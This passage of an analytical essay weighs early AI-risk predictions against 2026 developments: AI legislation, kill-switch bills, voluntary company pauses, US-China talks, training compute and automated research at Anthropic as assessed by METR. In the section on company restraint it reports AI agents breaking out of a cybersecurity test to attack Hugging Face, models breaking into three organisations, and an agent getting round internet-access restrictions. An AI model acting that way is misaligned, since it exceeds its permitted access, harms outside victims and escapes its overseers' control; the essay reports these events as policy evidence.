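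The laws that passed are milder. The New York legislature's original bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed and brought the final act close to SB 53. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 38 states have passed AI legislation, but California, New York and Colorado have each rolled back some of their rules after Silicon Valley protested.

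These laws are workable in the narrow sense that an official can check whether a company published a plan and reported an incident on time. The European rules go further by letting the Commission examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers are only a few months old, and their value will depend on whether the Commission uses them against a large American company despite objections from Washington.

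Yudkowsky's old argument still applies to the strictest bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody, not even experts, can tell from a half-trained model whether it will meet that definition. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* adds that regulators would have to decide when gains across many abilities had become too great. Despite this uncertainty, people who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

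But officials could enforce one rule in the same bill without answering that question. The rule would pause work on any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the new department had staff and safety rules. Ten thousand H100 chips would need about twelve days at full speed to perform that many operations, and several weeks in practice. A company could not easily hide that many chips or the electricity they use. The rule applies Hibbard's idea of limiting computing power, but its threshold is ten billion times larger because it counts the operations in the whole training run rather than the speed of the machine.

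In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that legislators would demand something "unbreakable" to control a rebellious machine. Legislators keep asking for a way to turn AI systems off. SB 1047 required one, and so would Sobel's amendment. A bipartisan House bill would let regulators slow, restrict access to, suspend or completely shut down a dangerous system, depending on the threat (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office). Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model for investigators. Yudkowsky thought such features were a mistake in 2001, but MIRI itself has wanted governments to build an "off switch" since 2024.

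This answers the enforcement part of his challenge. It is harder to judge whether these rules improve the odds, because only the weak ones have become law.

### The companies' own restraint

If any leading AI project was going to protect people better than governments could, it was most likely Anthropic, which was founded as the careful alternative to OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause on those grounds if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

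That summer the companies paused some of their training anyway. On 11–13 July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

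These pauses support Yudkowsky's prediction more than sceptics of the industry might admit, because companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars stopped work when no law required it. But they stopped after their systems had already broken into other people's computers, they chose how long to pause, and outsiders could not check whether their reasons for restarting were good. The victim of the July attack reported it first, which is especially damaging to the idea that the leading projects would know best what their machines were doing.

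Their leaders also seem to doubt that the companies can go on like this alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September that companies should deliberately slow the pace at which AI advances. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (The Jakarta Post, *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, 2026). Each of them would find it easier to slow down if the others had to do so too, as Grace's simple model of an arms race found. Anthropic's revised promise likewise makes the company's caution depend on how close its rivals are, an excuse that a rule binding every company would remove.

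Some of the best researchers may also have the best judgement about safety, but in 2026 they worked for firms that could lose their lead by acting on that judgement.

### The refusals

However, the governments with the most power over AI have mostly refused to restrain it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and while Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

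On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. Tom's Hardware calls it a promise to "self-police". In the Senate, by contrast, Republican Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack and called its conduct "reckless" (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

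Britain's government also rejected a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, which Sobel introduced in September. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP propose a law in a short speech, and such bills very rarely pass without ministers' help.

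From late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to lgonza, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department in charge of technology, industry voices outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. The comparison is a little unfair, because ControlAI had chosen to approach ordinary MPs and peers first, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. In the United States, a group of political committees backed by AI investors and executives has reported raising more than $75 million.

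In a 2001 chapter, Yudkowsky predicted this result but blamed it on officials' ignorance. The Trump administration has heard the argument from the heads of the companies and declines to act mainly because it wants to beat China. Yudkowsky's 2017 book, which stresses incentives, explains the refusals much better.

The Jakarta Post argues that governments become more willing to impose costly restrictions once they see AI as a matter of national security. That is plausible for Britain, where the letter to Burnham called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". But in Washington the same language has been used to justify developing AI faster, so campaigners who use it cannot be sure it will lead to restrictions.

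### The summits and the midterm elections

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, have made a little progress. After their September 2026 summit in Washington, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a formal dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

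The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

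These agreements do not limit how powerful an AI either country may build. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions among the things that could upset the truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

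Still, the two countries that matter most are now discussing the subject at the highest level. An alert channel and a shared testing method are also things a later treaty would need. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong thought agreements to avoid a race were more promising than a complete ban, and the Shenzhen talks are a very small version of what they had in mind.

In the United States, Trump's party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said that her party should begin the new session with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January. Democratic control makes hearings and votes more likely, but Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. A party that wins by opposing data centres also has no particular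 reason to work on extinction risk.

### Whether 2016 would have been the same

The nearest thing to a test from ten years earlier came in the summer of 2016, when the Obama White House asked the public for advice on AI and Soares answered on MIRI's behalf. That October, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy." It cited private-sector experts' view that general AI was at least decades away.

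This favours the defenders, since officials asked, heard from MIRI, and set the issue aside. But MIRI's was one of about 160 written submissions, and nobody followed it up by meeting legislators one by one. ControlAI found that a politician who ignores a letter may still sign a pledge after half an hour of conversation.

Expert opinion is the larger problem for the view that an early campaign would have worked. ControlAI's pledge opens with warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. In 2016 a campaigner could have quoted Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but Hinton still thought superhuman AI was decades off, and a politician's scientific advisers would probably have said the same. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began, the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in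 computer science.

Other evidence favours the critics. All of ControlAI's 125 signatures came before the attack on Hugging Face, so politicians did not need a serious accident to be persuaded. The September letter asked for a ban, a much stronger measure, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed it within two months of the attack. ControlAI published the letter and had probably already briefed many of the people who signed it. If so, a year and a half of meetings had built a group of supporters by the time of the attack, and earlier work might have built a larger one. State legislators who had already passed AI laws used the attack in a similar way. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), three sponsors called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all."

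ControlAI could compare the share of politicians who signed after meetings held before July 2026 with the share who signed after later meetings. If the two are close, accidents matter less than meetings. Letters from the 2000s and 2010s may survive in Sherman's office or the files of the few other legislators who took an early interest, and the replies would show how seriously they and their colleagues took the subject before there was anything to see.

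The people who signed already knew about ChatGPT, so neither source can show whether they would have signed without it. A better test would use a danger that has no product behind it yet. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that researchers might one day build "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life and which might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has built one, and few voters have heard of them. A campaign could brief politicians about mirror bacteria in the same way and count how many sign. If about half signed, that would suggest the early AI-risk community could have found allies in government long before 2023. If only one in twenty did, that would mean the community had to wait for more capable AI. Scientists agree more about mirror bacteria than they did about AI in 2016, though, so even a high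 rate would somewhat overstate the critics' case.

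## Whether small teams have decided the outcome so far

The growth of the AI industry tests the early AI-risk community's third attitude, the expectation that a small technical team would decide the outcome. That expectation combines two claims. The first is that a handful of gifted programmers would build the first superhuman AI. The second is that a handful of people would settle the world's fate, however many others had helped to build it. The second can be true even if the first is false. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, but President Truman and a few advisers decided how to use the bomb.

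Nobody has yet built the machine that both claims are about, so the evidence covers only the approach to it.

### What a leading model costs

In 2008 Yudkowsky did not expect the builders of a Friendly AI to need supercomputers. Companies have since improved AI largely by using more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a leading model, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, training a leading model in 2024 took about 270 million to 6 billion times as many operations as in 2010. Estimates for later models are less certain, because companies publish little about them.

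By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that insight can replace computing power, and a team that already knew the right training recipe would have needed far less. But by this estimate, finding the recipe took nine times as much computing power as the final training runs.

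Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of that pays for data centres that also serve customers, so it is not the cost of a single model, but it is 7,250 times the $100 million that Yudkowsky considered hard to raise in 2008. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratories' total staff also doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a company that started with 500 employees would have had between 2,000 and 4,500 two years later.

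On this evidence, the claim about building has been wrong so far. Even if its research had succeeded, a charity like MIRI would have needed a very rich partner to turn a good idea into a leading model.

### Hibbard's forecast of ownership

In his 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute, Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on "the $5,000 computers on researchers' desktops". He thought individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, which would then reach these organisations. Researchers might publish the ideas, develop them as employees or sell them, or a government might seize them and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

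Most of his list has come true. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them Google employees, published the transformer, the design that nearly all of today's chatbots use. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic later took billions of dollars from larger technology companies. Hibbard's price was also about right for the middle of the 2020s. Musk's xAI was running a cluster of about a hundred thousand H100 chips in 2024. At roughly $30,000 each, that many chips cost $3 billion, not counting the building or electricity.

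He also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be those able to form "close personal relations with huge numbers of people". This fairly describes a popular chatbot, though the machine Yudkowsky feared might have no users at all.

Hibbard was less accurate about who would choose the machines' values. He expected companies to overrule their researchers, but researchers founded or co-founded the leading laboratories, and several still run them. They have had more say than he predicted, although competition has since weakened some of their promises.

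The need for money also affects how such people behave. When Hanson described UberTool's plan to dominate most industries, Yudkowsky commented that he would be highly sceptical if the company "talked about discounted future cash flows and return on investment", because he thought people who really believed in such a plan would act differently. The exchange appears in their book. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) calls potentially the biggest such sale ever. Either its leaders do not expect to get far ahead of everyone else soon, or they cannot do so without other people's money.

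### Several companies at the front

A small team could still have decided the outcome if one company had pulled far ahead, but none has done so in public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The last column of the table converts each company's score into the share of votes Anthropic's best model should win against that company's best model.

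| Company | Arena score, March 2026 | Votes Anthropic's model should win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 51 per cent |
| Google | 1,494 | 51 per cent |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 53 per cent |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 58 per cent |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 61 per cent |

This is close to what Hanson's 2008 list of factors implied. He thought that with more competitors, the best would beat the average by a wider margin but the second best by a narrower one.

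The table could miss a lead, though. People who vote on chat answers may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in scientific research or hacking. Companies also keep their newest models private for a while, so one could be ahead without outsiders knowing.

### The people who make the decisions

The claim about control has more support. In 2026, a few chief executives decided when to stop training their most powerful models and when to resume. A few people at Anthropic also decided how much the public could learn about the speed of the company's research.

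That autumn Anthropic let METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do, study its internal data for about eleven weeks. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. MIRI gave a similar reason for secrecy in 2018. If companies succeed in keeping such information secret, they will also stop some of the leaks that Hanson expected to keep them level with one another.

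A few dozen people now make decisions that could affect everyone, but no group of them controls more than one company. Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, but METR estimated that in October his own company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Stopping alone would have given the lead to a rival. No single group can decide the outcome while several companies are nearly level.

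### How much of the research AI does

Automated research could make small teams important again, because AI systems might do most of the work that now takes thousands of employees. In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures and thought it was heading for the one in which people still choose the direction, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 (The Decoder).

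In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents an index of how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, which the company calls "leads", Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did none of it entirely alone.

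Anthropic measured its own work and used its own model to rate it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks for July from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The scale also moves in steps, so a modest improvement across many tasks already close to AL4 could produce a large jump.

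METR's study is the best outside check. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a broad set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of it. However, the result applies to well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence about causes came from interviews and staff surveys, in which people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. As METR understood it, AI also could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of building a model.

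METR thought Anthropic had described its progress too cautiously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. So Anthropic's own measurements do not seem to have exaggerated the trend, at least in that case.

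Amdahl's law limits how much partial automation can speed up a project. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

A company that automates its research would need fewer people but not necessarily less money, because its AI researchers run on expensive chips. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Automation could make the claim about building true in terms of headcount, but the small group would still need an enormous data centre, so it would not revive the plan of a charity with a hundred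 million dollars.

### Whether the improvement sustains itself

The first-mover argument depends on Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which takes off only if each improvement leads to more than one other, so a faster laboratory is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, asked whether AI research has reached that point. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips.

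Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. Judging by past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency, so that the same training needs a third of the computing power, adds about seven points to the index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. To keep progress going without extra people or chips, AI would therefore have to make research about three times as productive for every seven points it gains, or about 15 per cent more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Seven points would then make research only about 1.85 times as productive, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though it has been getting stronger.

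The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as they admit. They used an estimate of threefold growth in efficiency, but also cite a recent estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. If only that figure changes, the requirement falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already self-sustaining. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold, the requirement rises to about 22 per cent. Effort may well be growing faster than they assumed, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

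METR's later result does not contradict that of Cunningham and colleagues. AI can double a company's pace while its spending on chips and staff is rising, and the company can still slow down if that spending stops growing. But METR saw data from inside Anthropic that they did not use in September, and it found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within twelve months. It was not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

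Even a self-sustaining loop might not give its owner control of the world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from broad abilities that affect the economy. AI could improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer and much more slowly at others. This would weaken the first-mover argument, but perhaps not by much, because a computer can also check whether an attempt to break into a rival's network worked.

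### What would settle the question

If one company had a decisive lead, the gap between it and its rivals would keep growing. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and the leader doubles its pace while its rival stays at the old one. After a year, the rival is a year and a half behind. If both double their pace, the rival reaches each milestone only three months after the leader. Nobody has published a study like METR's for the other leading companies, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI's figure for AI coding suggests that Anthropic is not accelerating alone.

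Continued parity between companies would take longer to settle the question. Yudkowsky expected a project to look ordinary until shortly before it took off, so the close scores of March 2026 are only weak evidence against him. Continued parity would be much stronger evidence if AI came to lead most of the research at several companies and none of them pulled away, because recursive improvement would then be under way and Hanson would have been right that it does not favour a single winner.

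Outsiders may not be able to recognize an intelligence explosion in time. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that one may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Regular assessments like METR's at every leading company, covering unreleased models and with fewer redactions, would help the most. These may be possible, since Altman supported giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees in September.

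A team with a decisive lead would have less control over the outcome than Yudkowsky expected if a government noticed the lead early. The leading projects now depend on large data centres that officials can find, and Hibbard also listed the possibility of a government seizing the research.
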